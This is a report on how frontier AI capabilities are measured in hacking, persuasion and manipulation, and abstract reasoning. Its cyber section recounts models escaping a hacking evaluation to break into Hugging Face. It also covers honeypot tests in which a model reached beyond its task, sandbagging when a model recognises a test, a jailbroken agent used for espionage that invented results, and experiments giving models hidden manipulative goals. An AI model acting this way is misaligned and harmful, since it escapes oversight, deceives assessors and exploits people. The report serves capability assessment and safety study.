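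Only six tasks in the set take an expert eight hours or more, and AISI has few human timings for them. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so AISI can no longer use the set to find that model's limit. But the trend up to February doesn't depend on any single model. When AISI left out one model at a time, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

In a letter to businesses on 15 April, British ministers said AI cyber capabilities were doubling roughly every four months, according to Eastern Eye's *3 steps businesses must take to avoid AI cyberattacks*. The doubling refers to the length of the tasks that models can complete, which does not translate directly into harm. The damage a model could do may grow more slowly, or may jump when the model first becomes able to finish a whole attack.

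### A harder network: Zero Energy

AISI responded by building harder ranges. Zero Energy, the hardest so far, imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research, and its designers did not deliberately add a way in. AISI developed it over five months with the security firm SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, helped review the design. The models received no login details, and their only goal was to gain administrative control of the research systems.

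AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved the Zero Energy range in all 11 of its completed runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, although The Decoder had earlier reported that it performed best on "The Last Ones", a weakly defended network. Skill on such a network evidently doesn't guarantee success on a hardened one like Zero Energy.

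The attacks were cheap. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. At these prices, an attacker could afford to try many targets and fail often. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range.

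The models succeeded by forming hypotheses, designing experiments to test them, and building or repairing their own tools. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges and took it as a sign of stronger autonomous problem-solving. The result fits Schneier's prediction that hacking would follow from general ability, but it doesn't rule out that OpenAI trained the models harder on hacking.

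Several features made the range easier than a real target. Its machines had automatic protection, but there was no security team to respond to an intrusion. AISI turned off one Windows protection that worked badly in the simulation, and the software lacked the most recent updates. AISI also misconfigured the network's router, which gave the models access to internal systems from the start. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur quotes AISI as saying that the models began "from a position of assumed compromise". The test therefore provides a good deal of evidence about what the models can do inside a network, but little about whether they can get into one. AISI plans to test the two starting positions, inside and outside the network, separately.

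AISI nevertheless calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling", as The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports. Better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guide might have improved the models' performance. Many real networks are also less secure than Zero Energy.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

Observed misuse is the most realistic evidence, because the targets are real and may be defending themselves. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding agent to spy on roughly thirty organisations. The group tricked the model into treating the work as defensive testing. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) recount in *Sovereign by necessity* that the AI did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work, and people stepped in at only a few decision points. Only a few of the attempted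 break-ins succeeded. The model also exaggerated its findings and invented some results, so the attackers had to check its work.

Anthropic's misuse report of September 2026 covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. In most of the hacking cases, agents carried out stages of the attack themselves while people mainly chose targets and reviewed results, according to The Indian Express. One group, which Anthropic tentatively connects with the Russian-linked hackers known as Midnight Blizzard, targeted more than 20 organisations. It used agents to check whether security products had detected its malware and to rebuild it if they had.

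The attackers in the report did not use Anthropic's most advanced models, except in one case of illicit copying from a model, so the cases are a poor guide to what the best models could do. They also don't show how common such attacks are, because Anthropic chose them for their novelty and can't observe attackers who use other developers' systems. Anthropic's view is limited, so a lack of known cases would be weak evidence of safety.

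In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from ExploitGym, a hacking evaluation for which OpenAI had reduced their safeguards, and broke into Hugging Face. The break-in was neither misuse nor a planned test. Many news reports described the models as having gone rogue. Woodward and Rogoyski object that this description shifts responsibility away from the people who disabled the safeguards and failed to isolate the test. They are right about responsibility, but the incident is important evidence of capability because the models compromised a real company that nobody had prepared as a target. A single incident can't establish how often such attacks would succeed.

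### OpenAI's move from High to Critical

In February 2026 OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, and it later gave GPT-5.6 Sol the same rating. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra met the Critical threshold. By 1 September the company had concluded that it did.

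A model is Critical if it satisfies either of two conditions:

- It can find and exploit zero-days of all levels of severity in many hardened, critical systems without human help.
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

Most of the evidence OpenAI published in September concerns zero-days. The hardened browser and operating system are impressive examples, but the definition requires "many" systems, and these are only two. OpenAI may have had more evidence than it described, or it may have chosen to be cautious. The Zero Energy result is more relevant to whether the models can carry out a whole attack. AISI said it supports OpenAI's view that both Astra models are Critical, according to Constantin. That seems reasonable, although a stricter assessor might want the models to succeed against a target with a security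 team.

Because of the rating, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and at first let only a small group of testers use its most advanced hacking abilities. It also trained the model to refuse more reliably. In tests with "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get round a model's restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI and OpenAI turned such safeguards off when measuring what the models could do.

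### How tests go wrong

A score can be too low or too high as an estimate of capability, and the assessor needs to know which is more likely.

| Source of error | Example | Usual effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Weak elicitation | A tight limit on how much text a model may process | Too low |
| Leaked answers | Flaws that were public before the model's training | Too high |
| Undefended targets | A network with no security team | Too high for defended networks |
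| Unintended shortcuts | The router mistake in Zero Energy | Too high |
| A model that recognises the test | Deliberately poor performance | Too low |

AISI's weak elicitation in its work on time horizons is partly deliberate. It limits each model to 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) per task, because without the limit the best models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon. On the ranges, it allows up to 100 million tokens and expects performance to keep improving beyond that. The horizons therefore allow a fair comparison between models but understate what an attacker with more money could do with them.

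When Astra got its perfect score on ExploitBench, OpenAI suspected that the answers had leaked, so it built a new version from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra's score fell from 100% to 39%, according to *GPT-6 Astra*, an article by the technology company noze. Memorization may not explain the whole drop, because the newer flaws may be harder and the two scores may count different kinds of success. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the new version, and it found and exploited two previously unknown flaws in the process.

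Undefended targets cause a different kind of error, in which the score may be accurate for the range but misleading about anywhere else. A model that sets off twenty alarms on its way to the goal gets full marks in "The Last Ones", but a real company might have disconnected it after the first alarm.

Models that recognise a test are the most troublesome, because the error depends on how they respond. If a model holds back to avoid restrictions, as in the sandbagging experiments that Bengio and colleagues describe, assessors will underestimate its skill. If it behaves better than usual, they will overestimate its restraint. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test with "honeypots", tempting targets outside the assigned task. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach them in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI attributes the change to better alignment,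 but Astra would also have avoided the honeypots if it had recognised them as a trap.

### Official warnings and reasons for doubt

Intelligence agencies became much more worried during 2026. On 22 June the Five Eyes, an alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would transform hacking and defence: "The timeline is not years, it is months." Reuters' *‘Five Eyes’ intelligence alliance warns* (2026) noted that the statement gave few details and mostly repeated standard security advice.

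In November the NCSC told Britain to expect an AI-powered attack on its critical infrastructure within two years. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, said that a rise in incidents would not mean that AI had invented new ways to attack, according to The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*. He blamed old weaknesses that attackers can now find and exploit on a much larger scale. A month later AISI reported that models had devised techniques of their own. This doesn't contradict Horne, who was describing the attacks that organisations face rather than what the newest models could do in a test.

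The NCSC's response to Zero Energy was more urgent. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that it was possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own. He advised organisations to review any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier and to repair flaws within hours. But according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, he also said the test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team.

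There are good reasons to doubt that skill in tests will translate fully into successful attacks. In March 2026 the NCSC found that AI attacks were generally noisy and fairly easy to detect. That finding predates both Astra models, but Zero Energy doesn't overturn it, because nobody was monitoring the network. Most attackers may also have little need for new techniques. According to the NCSC's annual report, as cited in ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*, 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways, including phishing and the misuse of valid accounts. Where those weaknesses persist, AI mainly makes existing attacks faster and cheaper.

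Defenders can use the same tools. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how the institute had models search its own cloud systems for configuration errors. OpenAI reported the two V8 flaws that Astra discovered so that the maintainers could fix them. OpenAI's access restrictions should also give defenders some time before attackers have a comparable model.

That time may be short, because some developers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. AISI found that a leading open-weight model trailed the best closed models in hacking by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for models released in the first nine months of 2025. In July 2026 British and American government testers reported that the open-weight Kimi K3 had finished "The Last Ones" once in ten attempts. Their report came about three months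 after AISI announced the first success by any model. Haigh expects open models comparable to Astra to appear during 2027.

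## Measuring persuasion and manipulation

Assessors test whether an AI system can change people's minds by having volunteers, often thousands of them, answer questions before and after talking to a model. In such experiments, the best models now shift opinions more than expert humans do, at least in typed conversations between strangers. Researchers disagree about how much influence such models would give anyone outside an experiment.

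### Persuasion, manipulation and the routes to harm

Persuasion means changing what people believe or do through communication. Manipulation is persuasion that bypasses or exploits a person's reasoning instead of informing it. A doctor persuades a patient by explaining the risks of smoking, while a salesman manipulates a customer by inventing a deadline to keep him from comparing prices. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) counts manipulation as harmful even when it fails, because it interferes with a person's ability to decide. If it works, it may do further harm by leading the person to act against their own interests.

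The definition is clear enough, but hard to apply to a particular message. A warning that a pension fund could lose a quarter of its value may inform a saver who has never thought about the risk, but frighten an anxious one into selling at a bad moment. An assessor can't see from the transcript what the saver already knew or feared.

Akbulut and colleagues tried to get round this by counting eight manipulative cues, including appeals to guilt, false promises and false urgency. They had a language model label the messages. The model matched expert labels about 95% of the time on clear examples, but matched human labels only 57% of the time on difficult ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, the experts' agreement on the difficult messages was 0.15 with the model and slightly below zero with laypeople. The number of messages counted as manipulative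 therefore depends a good deal on who labels them.

A model's skill at persuasion could cause harm in several ways. A fraudster could use a model to talk to thousands of potential victims at once. A political party or a foreign government could use one to win votes. Someone who talks to a companion chatbot every night may become emotionally dependent on it, which gives whoever controls the chatbot power over them. A model could also pressure someone with privileged access, such as a bank employee who can release payments. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) add in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that a misaligned system could influence the people who audit it.

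Most experiments concern political opinions, partly because researchers can't ethically defraud their volunteers or make them emotionally dependent. The evidence is therefore much stronger for political influence than for the other routes.

### The standard experiment

Hackenburg and colleagues used a design common in this research. Participants rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigns them to a persuader, who argues for the policy in a typed conversation, or to a control group, which chats with a model about something unrelated to politics. Everyone then rates the policy again, and the researchers may ask once more weeks or months later.

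The effect is the average final rating in the persuaded group minus the average in the control group. If those averages were 62 and 50, the effect would be 12 points. Because people are assigned to the groups at random, the two groups should be similar before they talk, so the conversation is the most likely cause of any large difference afterwards. The control group also accounts for changes that would have happened anyway, such as people reconsidering when asked the same question twice. Researchers can use the first rating to adjust for where each person started, which makes the estimate more precise.

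These points are units on a scale, not percentages of people. An effect of 12 points could mean that everyone moved from 40 to 52, or that a quarter of the group moved by 48 points and the rest didn't move.

Some experiments also test human persuaders, which helps measure uplift, or how much a model adds to what people can already do. A model that persuades as well as an average volunteer mainly lets a campaign hold more conversations at a lower price, while one that beats the best professionals gives it a level of persuasive skill it couldn't get by hiring people.

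### AI against expert humans

The 2026 comparison with experts covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who didn't know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. Hackenburg and colleagues gave the human persuaders incentives, including prizes of up to £1,000 for the best in most groups. The elite debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 persuasive conversations in their careers.

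| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. It narrowed but didn't close their gap with the AI. No individual human had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average. Among participants who had opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group.

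The AI normally wrote 294 words per message with almost no delay, while debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers restricted the AI to human length and speed, it did exactly as well as the coached debaters. Its advantage in this setting therefore seems to come from how much it can write. That advantage still matters, because nobody who wants to persuade the public will impose such limits on an AI. But the experiment stopped the humans from pasting in prepared text, which a campaign's staff could do. The gap might also be smaller in speech, where neither side can deliver 300 words in a second.

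Most of the effect had faded when the researchers questioned 2,782 of the participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after their conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to a level indistinguishable from zero. A change of opinion that lasts ten months after a single chat is still notable, and makes it less likely that participants were just telling the researchers what they wanted to hear.

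### What makes a model persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran the largest study of what makes AI persuasive, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science*. They had 19 models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues, and randomly assigned the model one of eight strategies in each conversation. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Techniques that psychologists favour, such as appealing to the other person's moral values, did worse than the plain instruction.

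The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect well, with each additional claim associated with an extra 0.3 points. In the later comparison with experts, the AI made about 37 claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. The number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation between groups of conversations. But the claims may not be what persuades people. A longer list might contain the one argument that matters to a particular person, or it might just look impressive.

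The later stages of training affect a model's persuasiveness more than its size does. The 2025 study estimated that using ten times as much computing power in training would add 1.6 points, while two versions of GPT-4o of the same size, which OpenAI had trained differently in the later stages, differed by 3.5 points. The researchers also built a second model to predict which of at least a dozen possible replies would change the person's mind most, and used that reply each time. This raised the effect of a small open-weight model from about 6 points to 9, as much as a version of GPT-4o released in August 2024. Someone with modest resources could therefore build a highly persuasive model without any company's safeguards. The method added only about 0.6 points to leading commercial models.

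Personalisation made surprisingly little difference. Giving the model a person's views, and in some tests their age, gender and party, added about 0.4 points. Akbulut and colleagues point out that other researchers have found larger gains from messages tailored to a person's psychological profile. The results may differ because the studies personalised in different ways. Neither approach gives a model as much information about a person as a companion chatbot might have after a year of private conversation.

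In the 2025 study, the methods that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. Overall, 81% of claims were accurate. The newer GPT-4o got 62% of its claims right when told to argue with facts and 78% otherwise. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated from their results that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift opinions by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed, and that about 30% of its claims would be wrong.

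The falsehoods are probably a by-product, since a model pressed to produce many claims may run out of good ones. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Listeners don't seem to notice the falsehoods. In the comparison with experts, the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether participants felt their partner had lied.

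There is little sign that reasoning models are more persuasive. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, scored models on how often they could change another model's vote. The best performers included both QwQ-32b, a reasoning model, and DeepSeek-V3-0324, which is not one. The AI that beat the debaters replied in under a second on average, which leaves almost no time for extended reasoning. A proper test would compare the same model with and without extended reasoning, probably on a harder task than a short debate, such as winning someone's trust over several weeks.

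### Opinions and acts

Measuring opinions is cheap and lets researchers compare results across hundreds of issues, but most of the feared harms require someone to act, by voting, sending money or handing over a password. A person who tells a researcher that they now favour a policy may never do anything about it.

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, measured both. They had models urge 14,779 British adults to support one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Participants counted as having signed only if they entered their name and email address on a separate website. Compared with chatting about a neutral topic, these conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second.

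The methods that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and instructions, the correlation between the two effects was only 0.05. With so few combinations, the true correlation could be as high as about 0.5, but other results support the same conclusion. Arguing with facts was among the best strategies for changing opinions and the worst of eight for gaining signatures, although it still raised them by 16.2 points. The change in opinion came mainly from people who hadn't supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already had. This suggests that in an election, getting sympathisers to vote may require different methods from winning over opponents.

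These results left it uncertain whether the AI's lead over human experts would extend to people's actions, so Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether it could get people to donate more. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Some first talked to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity. Others talked to Claude Opus 4.6, which was instructed to explain what a donation achieves. The canvassers raised the average gift by about 7p and the model by about 21p. When the researchers offered participants another £1 four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

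Three times as much money is a striking result, but the money was a small windfall, which few people would guard as carefully as their savings.

### Google DeepMind's tests of manipulation

Google DeepMind lists harmful manipulation as a dangerous AI capability and wanted to measure more than ordinary persuasion. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments on the company's Gemini 3 Pro model with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. About a third read cards with one-sided information about a policy, an investment or a food supplement. The others talked to the model, which had a hidden goal, such as getting them to put more money into a risky fund. The researchers told the model to use manipulative techniques in half of these conversations and not to deceive anyone in the rest.

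The table gives the share of people who changed sides, out of those whose first answer went against the goal.

| Subject | Model told to manipulate | Model given only the goal | Information cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Investment | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Health supplements | 55% | 41% | 46% |

Akbulut and colleagues report these results as odds ratios. When the model was instructed to manipulate, 327 people switched investments and 175 didn't, so the odds of switching were 327/175, or 1.87. Among people who read the cards, the odds were 153/282, or 0.54. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 3.4, where 1 would mean no difference. The effect on people's actions was smaller. Of those who talked to the manipulative model about investments, 62% staked some of a real bonus on their chosen strategy, compared with 52% of those who read the cards.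 For policy petitions, the odds ratio was 1.3.

Telling the model to manipulate people changed its language far more than its effect on them. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of its messages contained a manipulative cue with those instructions and 8.8% without them, but about as many people changed sides either way. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change of mind, perhaps because people noticed them. Training a model to avoid such phrases might therefore do little to reduce its influence.

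The experiment doesn't isolate manipulation, because people may have changed sides for good reasons. The comparison with the cards also favours the model. Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025 that a conversation was 41 to 52% more persuasive than a written message from the same model, so some of the gain over the cards may come simply from having a conversation. The results do show that testing one topic in one country isn't enough. The model did best on investments and worst on health, and people in India responded differently from people in Britain and the United States on nearly every measure.

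### When models stand in for people

Experiments on people are slow and expensive, and a developer may release several models a year, so researchers use language models for parts of the work. In the 2025 study, models counted the claims and checked their accuracy, and their ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. This substitution is fairly safe because researchers could compare the models' answers with the humans'.

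The Shanghai AI Laboratory went further by replacing the person being persuaded with a model. In its 2025 tests, OpenAI's o4-mini played a voter, and nearly every model tested got it to change its vote more than half the time. The laboratory's update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), describes an experiment with people and also evaluates ten newer models on how well they can reverse another model's attitude or change its vote. These tests are useful for ranking models quickly and studying what happens when one AI agent tries to influence another.

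Simulated participants are poor evidence about humans. Developers train models to be agreeable, and the laboratory itself proposes correcting their "systemic compliance". Akbulut and colleagues found another distortion when they had models play their participants. When instructed to manipulate, Gemini used manipulative cues in 64.5% of its messages to these simulated people, about twice the rate with real ones. Simulating participants can therefore change how the persuader behaves as well as how often it succeeds.

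### From the laboratory to an election

The US midterm elections of November 2026 were the first since chatbots became part of everyday life. About half of American adults use chatbots, and about 42% of those users do so to search for information, according to survey figures in NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026). One voter in West Virginia spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. Campaigns were experimenting with AI text messages, sometimes to persuade, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026).

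Chatbots could also affect a vote by accident. In October, researchers for a nonprofit asked seven chatbots voters' questions. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports that 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were outdated or wrong, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for instance about a deadline. Anthropic, whose chatbot Claude did badly, replied that some of its safeguards may not have been active because of how the researchers connected to Claude. The nonprofit said it had found similar results through the ordinary website.

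All these reports appeared before the vote, so they can't show whether chatbots changed the result. Finding out afterwards will be hard, because nobody randomly assigned voters to use chatbots, and people who consult one about candidates may differ from those who don't.

The best available evidence on whether chatbots can change support for candidates comes from experiments around earlier elections. *Chatbots can meaningfully shift political opinions, studies find* (Myers and Rosenbluth, 2025) describes a study in Nature in which chatbots argued for one of the two leading candidates. About one voter in ten in Canada and Poland came to support that candidate, and one in 25 in the United States. One of the studies it covers found that a brief conversation was roughly four times as persuasive as a television advertisement.

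To estimate the change in an election result from such figures, one has to multiply the effect by the share of voters it reaches. If 2% of voters hold such a conversation and support for a candidate rises by 10 points among them, the candidate's total rises by 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 points. The cases below are all invented, though some use an effect or a rate of fading from the experiments.

| Invented case | Voters reached | Shift among them | Change in the total |
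|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign chatbot | 2% | 10 points | 0.2 points |
| The same, with the smaller American effect | 2% | 4 points | 0.08 points |
| The first case after fading to a seventh | 2% | 1.4 points | 0.03 points |
| Television advertisement, a quarter as persuasive | 40% | 2.5 points | 1 point |
| Slight bias in an assistant that half of voters use | 50% | 1 point | 0.5 points |

Large effects in the laboratory don't imply mass influence. The participants were paid to talk about politics, for a median of 14 minutes in the comparison with experts, and few voters would give a campaign's chatbot that much time. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) estimates that persuading one voter, including the cost of reaching people, costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 by traditional methods. That saving is too small to transform politics.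 The paper concludes that chatbots probably didn't yet pose a substantial threat to democracy through persuasion, although this could change if reaching people became easier.

The last row of the table is more worrying than the first. A company whose assistant people already consult doesn't need to find an audience, and a bias too small for any user to notice could have more effect than a campaign's best chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues likewise warn that those who build persuasive systems and decide which positions the systems argue for could gain power. The experiments can't show how likely this is, because in nearly all of them the researchers told the model to persuade.

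### Harms that need no mass audience

The reach calculation is a good objection to claims about whole populations, but a weaker one in a close contest. If 5 million people vote, 0.2 points is 10,000 votes. Switching those votes from one candidate to the other could overturn a lead of almost 20,000. At the prices above, they would cost between $480,000 and $740,000, which many campaigns could afford. But the other side could buy the same service, and the two efforts might largely cancel out.

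Fraud can be profitable even when it persuades very few people. Suppose a model holds conversations with 100,000 people and one in a thousand sends £5,000. The fraudster makes £500,000, yet a survey of everyone the model contacted would find almost no change on average. Until now a gang needed staff to hold those conversations, so a model that could do it cheaply, and for as long as needed, could matter even if it were no more persuasive than a person.

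Someone who wants access may need to persuade only one person. If each of n people gives in with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With 100 employees and a 1% chance for each, that is 63%. None of the experiments measured p for employees such as bank staff, who have training, rules and a job to lose, so a stranger's willingness to give away a £1 bonus is a poor guide to it.

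Organisations can also reduce this risk by requiring two people to approve every payment. If the 100 employees work in 50 fixed pairs, the chance that both members of at least one pair give way is about 0.5%, assuming that the two decide independently. The second approval adds much less protection if the argument that convinces one person also convinces the other, or if the first person vouches for the request.

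## Measuring abstract reasoning and its effect on other skills

Assessors can test directly for hacking and persuasion because both have recognisable results, such as a compromised network or a changed mind. Abstract reasoning applies to almost any problem, and assessors usually test it with puzzles and mathematics, where they can check the answers and have some control over what the system already knows.

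Logicians distinguish between deduction, induction and abduction:

- Deduction draws a conclusion that must be true if its premises are. If every train on a line stops at Reading, and the 8:15 runs on that line, then the 8:15 stops at Reading.
- Induction infers a general rule from particular cases. A commuter who has seen the 8:15 arrive late on twenty Mondays expects it to be late every Monday.
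- Abduction looks for the best explanation of an observation. A commuter who finds the platform empty at rush hour concludes that a train has just left.

Only deduction gives certainty. Induction might suggest that a train that has usually been on time will be on time next Monday, and abduction might suggest that a platform is empty because of a strike, but either conclusion could be wrong. A finished mathematical proof is deductive, so a computer can check it. Finding the proof usually takes induction and abduction too, because mathematicians look for patterns in examples and guess at what might explain them. Most conclusions in the natural sciences depend on induction and abduction, so scientists have to test them through observation or experiment.

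### Reasoning and recall

A model can answer a hard question by working it out or by recalling a similar one. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, separated the two by defining intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. The definition accounts for the system's prior knowledge, how much experience it has had, and how far the new tasks differ from that experience. Roughly, his formula divides the difficulty of the generalisation a system achieves by the sum of its prior knowledge and experience, then averages over many tasks.

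Suppose two programs play a new card game equally well, but one has practised on 50 games and the other on 5 million. A test of skill would give them the same score, but Chollet's measure would rank the first far higher, because the second may have seen almost every position before.

This distinction matters for assessing danger because a system that only recalls can make existing knowledge much easier to use, while one that reasons may supply knowledge that nobody has written down. But Chollet's measure does not track danger, because a system that needed enormous amounts of data to learn chemistry would score low even if it became better at chemistry than any human.

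The definition is also hard to apply to language models, because nobody knows exactly what a model has learned from a large part of the internet. Test designers therefore try to write problems that no model can have seen.

### What the tests isolate

| Test | What the system must do | What it mainly isolates | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI puzzles | Work out an unstated rule from a few examples or by experiment | Induction with little prior knowledge | Far removed from practical tasks |
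| FrontierMath | Solve unpublished mathematical problems that have known answers | Long deductions that use specialist knowledge | Errors in the problems; a right answer may come from wrong reasoning |
| Open research problems | Prove or disprove something that nobody has settled | Producing new results | No fixed level of difficulty; failures often go unreported |

Chollet published the first ARC puzzles with his definition of intelligence. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The newest version, ARC-AGI-3, uses small game-like environments without instructions, so the system has to discover both the goal and the rules by trying things out.

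Humans can solve all the environments in ARC-AGI-3. When the test was released in March 2026, the best AI score was 0.50%, according to the revised version of the paper *ARC-AGI-3* by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test. The foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. Astra scored 99.9% the same day with a different harness, which used OpenAI's own methods for managing the model's working memory. The lower score is fairer for comparing models, though the higher one may be a better guide to what a well-equipped model can do. The higher score also shows how much elicitation affects results even on a test of abstract reasoning.

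Tier 4 is the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that the best score on Tier 4 rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026. The first score was on a set of 50 problems, and the second was on a set of 43, after a revision that corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Errors may have lowered the early score, but they can't account for much of the rise. Even if errors had made 42% of the original Tier 4 problems impossible to get right, a score of 5% overall would have been only about 9% on the rest.

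Test results have also fed a long dispute over whether language models reason at all. *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (Cambridge Judge Business School, 2026) describes a study in *Nature* which found that the two sides were often using tests of different difficulty. The study's method, ADeLe, scores each task on 18 dimensions, including how much attention and reasoning it demands and how unusual it is. A model's results on many such tasks yield a profile that can predict its success on new ones. The researchers also found that existing tests often measured abilities other than the ones their designers intended, and concluded that models could reason, but only up to a limit. The study appeared in April, five months before Astra, and that limit has since moved.

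### The research results of 2026

Open problems are the best safeguard against recall because they have no published solutions to remember. In 2026, AI systems solved a series of them. The main check on many of the results was a formal proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step of an argument.

| Announced in 2026 | Result | Main check |
|---|---|---|
| May | Erdős's unit-distance conjecture is false | Independent mathematicians |
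| September | The Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down, under a disputed assumption | Lean |
| October | OpenAI's 722 manuscripts, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture | Lean for some |
| October | The Exponential Time Hypothesis is false | Lean, with a dispute over what it covers |
| November | The Generalized Riemann Hypothesis is true | Lean, with several independent checkers |
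| November | VP and VNP are different | Lean |

The unit-distance problem is to find how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Paul Erdős conjectured in 1946 that the number could not exceed n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) is a quantity that shrinks to zero as n grows. Aaronson (2026), in *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance*, called the problem one of the central open problems of discrete geometry. An internal OpenAI model found arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs for a fixed δ above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin later showed that δ could be 0.014. The extra factor, n^0.014, is only about 1.2 for a million points, but it grows without limit, which refutes the conjecture. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, OpenAI sent the proof privately to independent mathematicians, who wrote a 19-page companion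 paper.

Later results came too quickly to be examined as carefully. In August, OpenAI published solutions to ten problems and said that the main question in each had seen no progress for at least a decade. It said each solution cost less than $2,000. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, pointed out that the company did not reveal how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. An assessor needs that number, because ten successes in twelve attempts would indicate a much more reliable system than ten in a thousand.

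*The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) describes an earlier project that did report its failures. Javier Gómez-Serrano and his colleagues tried a system called AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It slightly improved on the best known solution for 23 of them, matched it for 36 and fell short for 8.

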